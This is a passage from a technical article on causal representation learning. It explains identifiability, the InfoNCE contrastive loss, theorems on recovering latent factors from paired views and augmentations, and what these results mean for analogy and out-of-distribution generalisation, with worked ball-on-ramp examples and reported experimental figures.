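# Causal representation learning with contrastive training: do disentangled factors support analogy and generalisation?

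## What causal representation learning promises and the terms it uses

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images, the separate factors that generated the data and the causal relations among them. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, but the scene can usually be described much more briefly by a few objects, their colours, sizes and positions, the lighting and the viewpoint. Traditional research on causality starts from variables that somebody has already defined and measured. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) described the missing step as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations" and hoped that models with such variables would keep working when conditions change.

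Much of the later work uses contrastive learning to find the factors, training a model to tell examples that belong together from examples that do not. Supporters claim that this training can recover the factors, and that a model which has them can reuse them in analogies and in situations absent from its training. This raises three questions, which may have different answers: whether training recovers the factors, whether recovered factors help with analogy, and whether they help outside the training distribution.

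### One scene and its factors

Suppose a picture shows a single ball on a gentle ramp, and three numbers describe the scene: the ball's colour $z_c$, its size $z_s$ and its position along the ramp $z_p$. These numbers are latent factors, hidden variables that helped to generate the observation, and together they form a vector $z$. A mixing function $g$ turns the factors into the observed data $x = g(z)$, here the picture's pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 entries, all determined by the three factors and a fixed background, and each factor affects many entries. An encoder $f$, usually a neural network, maps the picture back to a learned code $\hat z = f(x)$. CRL researchers commonly assume that $g$ is invertible, so that no two scenes produce the same picture.

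The same set-up applies to data other than images. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) give an example from genomics, where $x$ holds the expression levels of many genes in a cell and $z$ the activity of a smaller number of biological processes.

A disentangled representation is a learned code in which each factor has its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. If the ball grows but keeps its colour and position, only one coordinate of $\hat z$ changes. Earlier work often equated disentanglement with statistical independence between the coordinates, which is too narrow. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that forks and knives often appear in the same pictures, yet we would still want a representation to separate them.

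Factors can also cause one another. Suppose that larger balls roll further before they stop. A structural causal model writes this down as one equation per variable:

$$z_c := u_c, \qquad z_s := u_s, \qquad z_p := 2z_s + u_p .$$

The $u$ terms are independent noise. In general, each equation has the form $z_j := m_j(\mathrm{pa}_j, u_j)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_j$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $z_j$, and the function $m_j$ with its noise is the mechanism that sets $z_j$. An intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Making every ball size 1 changes the positions to $2 + u_p$, but gluing every ball at position 0 does not change the sizes. A statistical model of the two variables does not capture this asymmetry. It can show that a ball far down the ramp is probably large, but not that carrying a ball down the ramp leaves its size unchanged. Fixing a variable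 to a constant is a hard intervention, whereas covering the ramp in felt, so that the 2 in the third equation becomes a 1, is a soft one.

The joint distribution of size and position can be factored as $p(z_s)\,p(z_p \mid z_s)$ or as $p(z_p)\,p(z_s \mid z_p)$, so someone who has recovered both variables perfectly still cannot tell which causes the other. Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the factors and the mixing function, from causal identifiability, which concerns the causal graph, and neither implies the other. They report a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that recovering the graph requires at least one intervention on each latent factor, even when the mixing function is linear.

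### Why pictures alone do not suffice

How could an encoder find $z$ from a pile of unlabelled pictures? In general it cannot, and two factors are enough to see why. Leave position aside and suppose that colour and size, on suitable scales, are independent standard Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_c - z_s}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_c + z_s}{\sqrt 2} .$$

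Both new variables have mean 0. Each has variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Since the two are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, and so $z'$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. (The density of $z$ depends only on $z_c^2 + z_s^2$, the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves.)

A second mixing function, $g'(z') = g(R^{-1}z')$, first undoes the rotation $R$ and then applies the original function. It produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled pictures can distinguish the two models. The factors are colour and size in the first model, and scaled versions of "colour minus size" and "colour plus size" in the second. A ball with colour 1 and size 1 has rotated coordinates $(0,\ 1.41)$. Raising its colour to 2 without changing its size changes both coordinates, giving $(0.71,\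 2.12)$.

The same problem arises when the factors are not Gaussian, as Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. One can pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform, transform the result into a Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the first two steps. The resulting factors have the same distributions as the originals but mix the original factors together. They also adapt a 1999 theorem by Hyvärinen and Pajunen to show that, without further assumptions, one could declare any single pixel to be one of the independent components, a conclusion they call absurd.

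Locatello, Bauer and colleagues turned this line of argument into an impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019). Let $z$ have more than one component, and let its density be a product $\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $h$, from the support of $z$ onto itself, such that $h(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and $\partial h_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for every $i$ and $j$. The derivative condition means that $z$ and $h(z)$ are completely entangled, because a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $h(z)$. If an unsupervised method returns a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$, that code is entangled with respect to $h(z)$, and the data are equally consistent with either set of factors. The impossibility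 holds even with infinitely many samples, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real scenes have structure that a learning method might happen to favour. To see how much this helps in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods, each at six strengths of regularisation and with 50 random seeds. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true factor labels, which an unsupervised learner does not have.

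One can get around this problem by restricting the mixing function or by collecting richer data. Khemakhem and colleagues did the latter. They assumed that each observation comes with an extra observed variable, such as a class label or a time stamp, and that the factors are independent given its value. In the ball example, suppose the pictures come in two labelled collections. In the first, colour and size both have variance 1, as before. In the second, colour has variance 4 and size still has variance 1. The rotated pair now has covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ in the second collection, so it is no longer independent. The only rotations that keep the factors independent in both collections are quarter turns, which swap the factors or flip their signs. Changing only the means would not rule out the other rotations, because rotated Gaussian factors with new means are still independent. Khemakhem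 and colleagues proved more generally that if the extra variable changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways, the model recovers a fixed transformation of each factor up to a linear map. In many cases, roughly those where more than the means change, only the order of the factors and a rescaling of each one remain undetermined.

### How much recovery counts

A result of this kind proves identifiability, which means that any model that fits the data perfectly must recover the true factors, up to a stated ambiguity. The size of that ambiguity matters a good deal. The definitions of component-wise and block identifiability below follow *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

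| Level | Relation of the learned code to the true factors | A code for the ball that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Component-wise | $\hat z_j = \psi_j(z_{\pi(j)})$: each coordinate is an invertible function of one factor, in any order | $(z_s^3,\ -z_c,\ 2z_p)$ |
| Block | $\hat z_{B_k} = \Psi_k(z_{B_{\pi(k)}})$: each group of coordinates is an invertible function of one group of factors | two numbers that jointly fix colour and size, and a third that fixes position |
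| Linear | $\hat z = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible | $(z_c - z_s,\ z_c + z_s,\ z_p)$ |

The levels are not ordered from weaker to stronger. A code that stores the cube of the size is component-wise correct but not linear in the factors, while the rotated code is linear in the factors but does not separate them.

Experimenters usually score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They correlate every learned coordinate with every true factor, choose the best one-to-one pairing, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. For the 45-degree rotation, each coordinate correlates at $1/\sqrt 2$ with each factor, which gives an MCC of 0.71. Yet a linear regression on the same two coordinates would predict colour and size without error. So a code can have a middling MCC without losing any information, and an MCC of 0.7 does not mean that the code captures 70 per cent of the factors.

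### What contrastive training adds

The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The model receives a context $c$, say one picture of a ball, and a set $X$ of $N$ candidates. One candidate $x^+$ is the true partner of $c$, and the other $N-1$ are random draws from the data. The model gives every candidate a positive score $s(x, c)$, and training minimises

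$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{s(x^+, c)}{\sum_{x_j \in X} s(x_j, c)}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. With four candidates, if the partner has a log-score of 3 and each of the others has 0, the probability is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If the model gave all four equal probability, the loss would be $\log 4 = 1.39$. In image models the score is often $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$, where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of the two codes and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model discriminates between candidates.

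By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, which is how much more common $x is next to $c$ than in the data overall. The number of random candidates does not change this optimum. Training determines the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant, so *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) rejects the common practice of plugging the learned score directly into an estimate of how much information two variables share.

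How the pairs are chosen determines what information the code has to keep. If partners always show the same ball at unrelated positions, position does not help identify a partner, and the encoder can drop it. The loss also depends on the codes only through their scores. If the score depends only on the dot product of two codes, rotating all the codes together leaves every score unchanged, so the ambiguity described in the previous section arises here too. Researchers have nevertheless proved that, under further assumptions about the factors and the pairs, InfoNCE recovers the factors up to ambiguities of this kind.

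A code can be useful even if no one has shown that it separates the underlying factors. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on 100 hours of speech, using later moments of a recording as the true partners of earlier ones, and then fitted a linear classifier to the model's code. The classifier identified the correct speech sound, out of 41, in 64.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.6 per cent for a network of the same design trained directly on the labels. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised its accuracy to 72.5 per cent, so the code contained some information that a linear classifier could not use.

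"Contrastive" refers to at least three kinds of comparison in this literature. The first is between views of the same scene. For example, two photographs of the same ball, taken under different lighting or from different positions, are treated as a pair, and the model learns what they share.

Contrastive training can also compare environments with different interventions. The model learns to predict which collection a picture came from, for example the ordinary one or one in which the mechanism that generates sizes has been changed. Since both collections use the same invertible $g$, its effect cancels in the ratio of their densities, which depends only on the mechanism that changed. Time-contrastive learning (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) is an early related method that cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment a data point belongs to.

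Contrastive training on puzzles uses a different contrast, between candidate answers. The model sees an incomplete pattern and has to score the correct completion above the wrong ones. This rewards the model for detecting whatever separates right from wrong answers, most likely a relation between panels. It may or may not require the factors of any single panel.

Li and colleagues offer a formula that puts contrastive training and causal assumptions side by side:

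$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Omega(\hat z, x)\,\big].$$

The task term, which can be reconstruction, prediction or InfoNCE, specifies what information the code must preserve. The constraint $\Omega$, weighted by $\lambda$, specifies what structure the code must have. In CRL this is a causal structure, such as sparse influences among the factors or independence given an extra variable. They argue that a task alone often does not determine the structure. For example, in a video of a moving person, one joint constrains another within the same frame, and a network can predict the next frame well from a code that does not separate the two.

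They then held the causal constraint fixed and varied the training task on two scenes from CausalVerse, a synthetic benchmark with known factors. Contrastive learning scored highest on both. On robot videos with 57 factors, its MCC was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for reconstruction and 0.08 for masked reconstruction, in which the model fills in hidden parts of the input. On images of a ball on a slope, with seven factors, the scores were 0.62, 0.48 and 0.38, in the same order. This is decent evidence that the choice of task matters, though only from two simulated scenes. The absolute scores are less encouraging. In the contrastive video model, $R^2$, the share of variation in the true factors that the code accounts for, was 0.92 while the MCC was 0.36, which means the code captured nearly all the information about the factors but mostly didn't give each factor its own coordinate.

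### What counts as analogy, and as generalisation

The usual definition of analogy comes from psychology. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, split what people know about a situation into attributes, which take one argument, as in LARGE(x), and relations, which take two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). An analogy carries relations from a familiar domain to a new one and leaves most attributes behind. "The atom is like the solar system" conveys that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. The number of shared features therefore doesn't determine how good an analogy is. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

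People also select among relations, carrying over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but ignoring the fact that it is hotter. Gentner explains this by systematicity, the preference for mapping whole systems of relations connected by higher-order relations such as CAUSE. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit form such a system, in which changing one changes the others, and heat is not part of it.

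Separate factors might help with analogy. To solve "Small blue ball is to large blue ball as small red ball is to what?", a model could copy the change in the size coordinate and ignore the colour coordinate. But disentanglement is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving analogies by vector arithmetic. A disentangled code could store the cube of the size, in which case the step from size 1 to size 2 changes the code by 7 and the equal step from 2 to 3 changes it by 19. In a code that is correct only up to a linear map, a unit increase in size always adds the same vector, whatever the ball's colour, so vector arithmetic works even if the factors are not disentangled. A larger problem is that a list of factors is a list of attributes, in Gentner's sense, and something else has to compute the relations between objects and decide which of them matter. Gentner's theory takes a description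 in terms of objects and relations as given.

Most theory in machine learning assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, which can happen in several ways. The training support is the set of factor values and combinations that occur in training. Suppose the training pictures show small red, small blue and large blue balls. Handling a large red ball then requires compositional generalisation, because the size and colour are familiar but their combination is new. If a ball is twice the size of any in training, handling it requires extrapolation.

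Other shifts involve neither. If red balls were mostly small in training and are mostly large in the test, every combination may have appeared in training, and only the frequencies have changed. If the camera is out of focus, the mixing function itself has changed, and an encoder that inverted the old one is not guaranteed to work on the new pictures. A model's success on one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence that it will handle the others.

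Identifiability proofs are of limited help here because they constrain the encoder only on the training support. Some also require every combination of factor values to have a non-zero probability, as Moran and Aragam describe. A test of compositional generalisation deliberately withholds some combinations from training, so it violates that requirement.

### The argument as a chain

The argument for causal representation learning is that contrastive training makes the true factors identifiable by supplying information that unlabelled data lack, and that a model with those factors can reuse them, which supports both analogy and generalisation.

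Schölkopf and colleagues contribute the causal part of the chain, from true factors to reuse, and base it on two ideas. One is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that the process that generates the data consists of autonomous modules, so that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. Their example is a set of weather stations with altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$. The distribution of altitudes, $p(A)$, differs between Austrian and Swiss stations, while $p(T \mid A)$, which reflects physics, stays nearly the same. A model that stores $p(A)$ and $p(T \mid A)$ therefore has to update only $p(A)$ when it is applied in the other country, whereas a model that stores $p(T)$ and $p(A \mid T)$ has to relearn both.

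The second idea, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. Dimming the lamp above the ramp changes every pixel, but in a causal description it changes only the lighting. If both ideas hold, a model with the right modules should need few new examples in a new setting, because most of what it learned still applies. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, adopts both ideas as its guiding principles.

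These are reasons to expect reuse, but they fall well short of demonstrating it. Schölkopf and colleagues present sparse shift as a hypothesis, and concede that researchers do not agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations and that the usual split into training and test sets may be inadequate for checking them. Moran and Aragam, who favour the programme, write only that causal models are "widely believed" to transfer across changing contexts.

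Each link therefore needs its own evidence. An identifiability theorem assumes a perfect fit to the whole distribution, which no trained network achieves, so experiments must measure how much of the recovery survives in practice. Even a high recovery score doesn't show that a later system uses the separated coordinates. That system may do equally well with a tangled code, or it may learn a coincidental pattern in its own training data whichever code it receives. There was already evidence against the link from disentanglement to usefulness before the 2021 paper appeared. One common argument for disentangled codes was that a new task should need fewer labelled examples, but Locatello and colleagues found no such saving among their 12,000 models.

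## Contrastive learning on paired views: when it recovers the hidden factors

The claim that contrastive training can recover the true factors is the best-supported part of the argument, because researchers have proved theorems about it. The theorems go back to *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016), which introduced time-contrastive learning, a segment-prediction method.

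To see why this should reveal hidden factors, take two equally large collections of ball pictures that differ only in the variance of the colour, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The log-odds of the best possible classifier are

$$\log\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)} = \tfrac{3}{8}\,z_c^2 - \log 2 .$$

The shared mixing function cancels from the ratio, and only the colour remains. A network that sorts the pictures as well as possible must therefore compute the squared colour. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that, if there are many segments and the factors' variances change independently enough across them, the network's last layer computes linear combinations of such functions, one function for each factor. These functions are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing linear combinations, can separate them.

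In a simulation with 20 artificial sources mixed nonlinearly, the method recovered these functions reasonably well, while all the comparison methods failed. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained it on recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier could then tell from the learned features whether a volunteer was receiving sounds, images, touches or no stimulus, and it was more accurate with these features than with those from the other methods.

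### From matching pairs to a rotated copy of the factors

Still images have no time segments, so practitioners make two views of each image by cropping it or distorting its colours (called augmentations), then train an encoder with InfoNCE to match views of the same image. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) worked out what this training recovers for idealised pairs.

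In their main theorem, the $N$ factors of a scene form a vector $z$ of length 1, and scenes cover the sphere of such vectors uniformly. The partner $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian centred at $z$:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ puts partners closer together. An invertible mixing function $g$ turns both vectors into pictures, and the encoder $f$ gives a pair the score $\exp(f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau)$. The sphere is an odd space for colours and sizes, since a ball with an extreme colour would need to be medium-sized. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it because practitioners usually scale their codes to a fixed length.

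The proof starts from the best possible InfoNCE score, which is proportional to $p(\tilde x \mid x)/p(\tilde x)$. The mixing function cancels from this ratio, just as it did between the two collections, and $p(\tilde z)$ is constant, which leaves $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$. Write $h = f \circ g$ for the map from the true factors to the code. Taking logarithms, a perfectly trained encoder satisfies

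$$\frac{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)}{\tau} = \kappa\, z^\top \tilde z + c(z),$$

where $c(z)$ does not depend on the partner. Let all codes have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a learnable rescaling at the end of the network can arrange. Setting $\tilde z = z$ then gives $\kappa = \kappa + c(z)$, so $c(z) = 0$, and the similarity of any two codes is a fixed multiple of the similarity of the two scenes' factors. (Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same equation by a different route. They show that with infinitely many random candidates the loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one that the encoder implies, which is smallest when the two coincide.)

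It remains to show that $h$ is linear. Let $e_i$ be the scene whose $i$th factor is 1 and whose other factors are 0. The vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are orthogonal and equally long, so their codes are too. The dot product of $h(z)$ with $h(e_i)$ is $\tau\kappa z_i$, and these $N$ numbers determine $h(z)$ completely:

$$h(z) = \sum_i z_i\, h(e_i).$$

The encoder undoes the nonlinear mixing function and recovers the hidden factors up to an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and a constant scale. The only assumption about the mixing function is that it is invertible.

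### Removing the rotation

Recovering the factors up to an orthogonal map is a strong result, but it is not disentanglement, because rotating all the codes together changes no dot product and so leaves the loss unchanged. A scene at $(1, 0)$ and a partner at $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6 before and after a 45-degree rotation, although each coordinate of the rotated code mixes both factors. This mixing does not harm analogies by vector arithmetic, but it is a problem for changing one factor while leaving the rest alone.

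The rotation remains undetermined because the assumed distribution of partners is the same in every direction. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore proved a second set of results for factors that fill a convex region such as a box. These results assume that the partner density is proportional to $e^{-\delta(z, \tilde z)}$ for some distance $\delta$, and that the loss uses the same distance. If $\delta$ comes from a norm, training recovers the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If $\delta$ is an $L^p$ distance with $p \geq 1$ and $p \neq 2$, only the order, signs and scales of the factors remain undetermined.

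The case $p = 1$, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution, shows why. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each factor. If a partner differs from the original only by 1 in colour, the $L^1$ distance is 1. After a 45-degree rotation the same step is $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an $L^1$ distance of 1.41, so a rotated code assigns this pair the wrong probability and has a higher loss. The ordinary Euclidean distance, $p = 2$, is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two codes. *DSReg* (2026) distinguishes them using the pattern of dependencies among the factors instead of the pair distribution.

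In a test of these theorems with ten artificial factors on a sphere and all assumptions satisfied, a linear regression on the trained network's code explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in the true factors. The same regression explained 99.7 per cent for a network trained on the true factors and 67 per cent for the raw observations. In the main comparison, the figure stayed at or above 98 per cent even when the distributions violated the assumptions. Recovery collapsed only when the scenes as a whole were more tightly clustered than the partners of any one scene, because true partners then look no more alike than random pairs.

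For images, Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 pictures of a teapot. Ten factors control the teapot's position, rotation and colour, the colour of the ground, and the position and colour of a spotlight.

| Source of the partners | Space of the codes | $R^2$ (linear) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian steps in the true factors | Box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian steps in the true factors | Unbounded | 0.96 | 0.55 |
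| Laplace steps in the true factors | Box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian steps in the true factors | Sphere | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the first two rows, both codes contain nearly all the information about the factors, but the MCC drops to 0.55 without the box, so linear recovery does not guarantee disentanglement. The box helps because a rotated box no longer fits inside an upright one. This result goes beyond the theorem, which does not cover Gaussian steps.

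Only the last two rows resemble ordinary practice, and their scores are much lower. Codes on a sphere distort factors that fill a box, and augmentations produce a distribution of partners quite unlike the assumed one. In every row with a high score, the experimenters made the pairs by taking small steps in the true factors and looking up the nearest rendered picture, which is impossible with photographs.

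Zimmermann and colleagues also tested natural pairs from video, using frames an average of 0.05 seconds apart from KITTI Masks, a set of pedestrian outlines from driving videos. With unbounded codes, the MCC was 0.77 for a loss designed for Laplace-distributed changes between frames and 0.58 for one designed for Gaussian changes. The Laplace distribution fits better because most factors barely change from one frame to the next and a few change a lot. The choice of distance therefore matters on real motion too, though 0.77 is well below the scores on rendered images.

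### Weaker assumptions about the factors

Uniformly distributed factors are rare outside simulations, and causally related factors are not even independent. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, dropped both requirements. Their scenes can have any distribution over a connected region, and their partners follow

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{Q(\tilde z)}{Z(z)}\, e^{-d(z, \tilde z)},$$

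where $Q$ makes some partners more common than others whatever the original scene, and $Z$ normalises. The log density ratio is now

$$-d(z,\tilde z) + \log Q(\tilde z) - \log p(\tilde z) - \log Z(z).$$

Only the first term depends on both members of the pair. Matthes and colleagues add two small networks to the score, each of which takes the code of one member as input, and these can model the other terms. The encoder then has to model only the distance, and the rest of the argument is much the same as before.

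Four contrastive losses, including InfoNCE, have been proved to recover the hidden factors up to an affine transformation. When the distance between the factors $z$ and $\tilde z$ of two paired views has the form $\sum_i (|z_i - \tilde z_i|/\sigma_i)^\beta$, with any positive $\beta$ except 2, each factor can provably be recovered up to order, sign and scale. This stronger recovery is provably impossible at $\beta = 2$, the Gaussian case. The main restriction is that the loss must still use the right distance, so whoever chooses the loss has to know roughly how paired views differ.

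In experiments by Matthes and colleagues, InfoNCE reached an MCC above 0.99 with correlated factors in a box and between 0.96 and 0.99 or slightly higher with factors in a hollow ball, a region that is not convex. Replacing the two extra networks with a learnable constant barely changed these scores, so InfoNCE may tolerate more uneven distributions than the proof allows. All four losses did worse as the number of factors grew and when partners were very close together. Matthes and colleagues suggest that very close partners cause trouble because the score of a random pair becomes too small to compute with.

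*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) extended such guarantees to methods that don't use random negative examples. These guarantees also leave the distribution of the scenes unconstrained, and only the distribution of one observation given another has to match.

### Augmentation as an intervention on style

In all these theorems, every factor can differ between the two views, but augmentations are meant to leave some factors unchanged. Distorting the colours of a photograph, for example, should not change the animal in it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models this by dividing the factors into content $c$, which is always the same in both views, and style $s$, which may change.

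Their model is also explicitly causal:

$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s).$$

Content may influence style, but not the reverse. An augmentation is a soft intervention that replaces $f_s$ with a noisier mechanism while keeping the values of the noise terms $u_c$ and $u_s$ fixed. The augmented picture therefore shows how the same scene would have looked with a perturbed style. Factors within each group may depend on one another in any way, so the ball's size and position could both be content even though one causes the other.

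The theorem closest to practice concerns an encoder whose code lies in the unit cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of content factors, and which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(f(x)).$$

The first term is small when the two views have similar codes. The second is the entropy of the codes, which is largest when they fill the cube evenly. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of random candidates grows.

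Neither term can be negative, because the first is a squared distance and the second is minus the entropy of a distribution on the unit cube, and that entropy is at most 0. An encoder that extracts the content and spreads it evenly over the cube makes both terms zero, so every other minimiser must do so too. If a minimiser's code changed with style anywhere, some pairs would get different codes, because each style factor has a positive chance of changing and its new value can fall anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the old one. The first term would then be positive, so the code must depend only on content. Because it fills the cube evenly, it cannot merge different contents, which makes it an invertible function of all the content factors, a property called block identifiability. If augmentation changes only the colour of the ball, the code determines size and position jointly, but one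 coordinate could be their sum and the other their difference.

In artificial data with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear regression on the code explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variation in content. It explained 7 per cent of the variation in style when all factors were independent, and 80 per cent when content caused style and the factors in each group were correlated. The 80 per cent is consistent with the theorem, because a code that contains only content can still predict style when content causes it.

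The image experiments are more troublesome. Causal3DIdent extends the teapot pictures to seven object classes and adds causal links among the factors. Hares, for example, tend to take on the colour of their surroundings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders with different augmentations and tried to predict each factor from the code. The table gives $R^2$ for the continuous factors and a linear classifier's accuracy for object class, where guessing would yield about 0.14.

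| Difference between the views | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| True hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| True positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

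When the experimenters changed the true factors directly, the results mostly followed the theory: the changed factors disappeared from the code and the class remained. Results with image augmentations were less predictable. Cropping does not change an object's class, so class should count as content, yet small crops alone reduced the class score to chance level. The code recorded the background hue perfectly and none of the other factors in the table. Background hue is an easy way to tell which crops belong together, and the network apparently learned only that, although at the true optimum it should have kept all the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to several mismatches with the theory, among them that augmentations change several factors at once and introduce variation absent from the original pictures. Combining crops with colour distortion removed the shortcut and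 raised the class score to 1.00.

### What augmentation discards

The combination that works best for recognising objects removes almost all information about the background hue. The object's hue scores 0.30, the same as when the experimenters changed all the hues directly, so this score may only reflect what can be inferred about colour from the other factors. An encoder trained in this way could not solve "small blue ball is to large blue ball as small red ball is to what?", because its code does not preserve the difference between red and blue, and later training on top of the code cannot restore it.

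This loss follows from the theorem, in which content means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. Whoever picks the augmentations therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, which factors the code will keep. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about this for medical imaging in particular.

Real augmentations are not all-or-nothing either. A strong crop changes position drastically, while a slight blur changes sharpness only a little. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, model this with a separate concentration $\Lambda_{ii}$ for each factor:

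$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{-(\tilde z - z)^\top \Lambda (\tilde z - z)}.$$

When all factors have the same concentration, the model reduces to that of Zimmermann and colleagues. It comes close to a split between content and style when some factors have very high concentrations and the rest have low ones. Standard InfoNCE weights all coordinates equally, and when concentrations differ it loses information about the factors that vary most. Rusak and colleagues added a learned weight for each coordinate to the loss and proved that this recovers all the factors, up to orthogonal maps among those with equal concentrations. A factor whose concentration differs from all the others is therefore recovered on its own, up to sign.

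On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs, the modified loss recovered more of the information that InfoNCE had dropped, but classification accuracy fell. Better recovery therefore does not automatically make a model more useful. These codes seem to work well for classifying objects partly because they drop colour and position.

### Pairs that vary too little

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) show in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that augmenting less can make recovery worse, even though it keeps more factors fixed and so puts fewer at risk of being discarded. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost any scene, the partner view can fall in any region of factor values that occurs in the data. This condition fails if even one factor is always the same in both views.

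They return to the sphere and write $z = (u, v)$, where $u$ is fixed within each pair and $v$ varies. Then they compare the true factors with a slightly squeezed version,

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\lVert (u, \lambda v) \rVert},$$

with $\lambda$ just below 1. Take a scene at $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and a partner at $(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, which share the first factor. Their dot product is 0.36. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it rises to 0.41, so the squeezed code makes true partners look more alike. The squeeze also makes the codes fill the sphere less evenly, but for small squeezes this penalty grows only with the square of $1 - \lambda$, while the gain grows in proportion to it. Some distorted code therefore has a strictly lower loss than the true factors or any rotation of them, and neither more data nor a larger network changes that.

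In their simulations with three factors on a sphere, an ordinary network had a linear $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for all five mixing functions when every factor varied. The MCC was only 0.78 to 0.86, as expected from a leftover rotation. Holding one factor fixed within pairs reduced the $R^2$ to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the mixing functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. With ten factors and a linear mixing function, fixing one factor reduced the $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.02.

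These numbers do not necessarily contradict the content-and-style theorem, which guarantees that the fixed factor survives, because the two papers measure different things. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ask whether some nonlinear function of the code gives the content, while Zaliaduonis and colleagues ask whether a linear function gives all the factors. Still, a three-factor code that kept the fixed factor in linear form and lost the rest would score about 0.33. Most of the trained codes scored less, so they must also have distorted the fixed factor or lost part of it.

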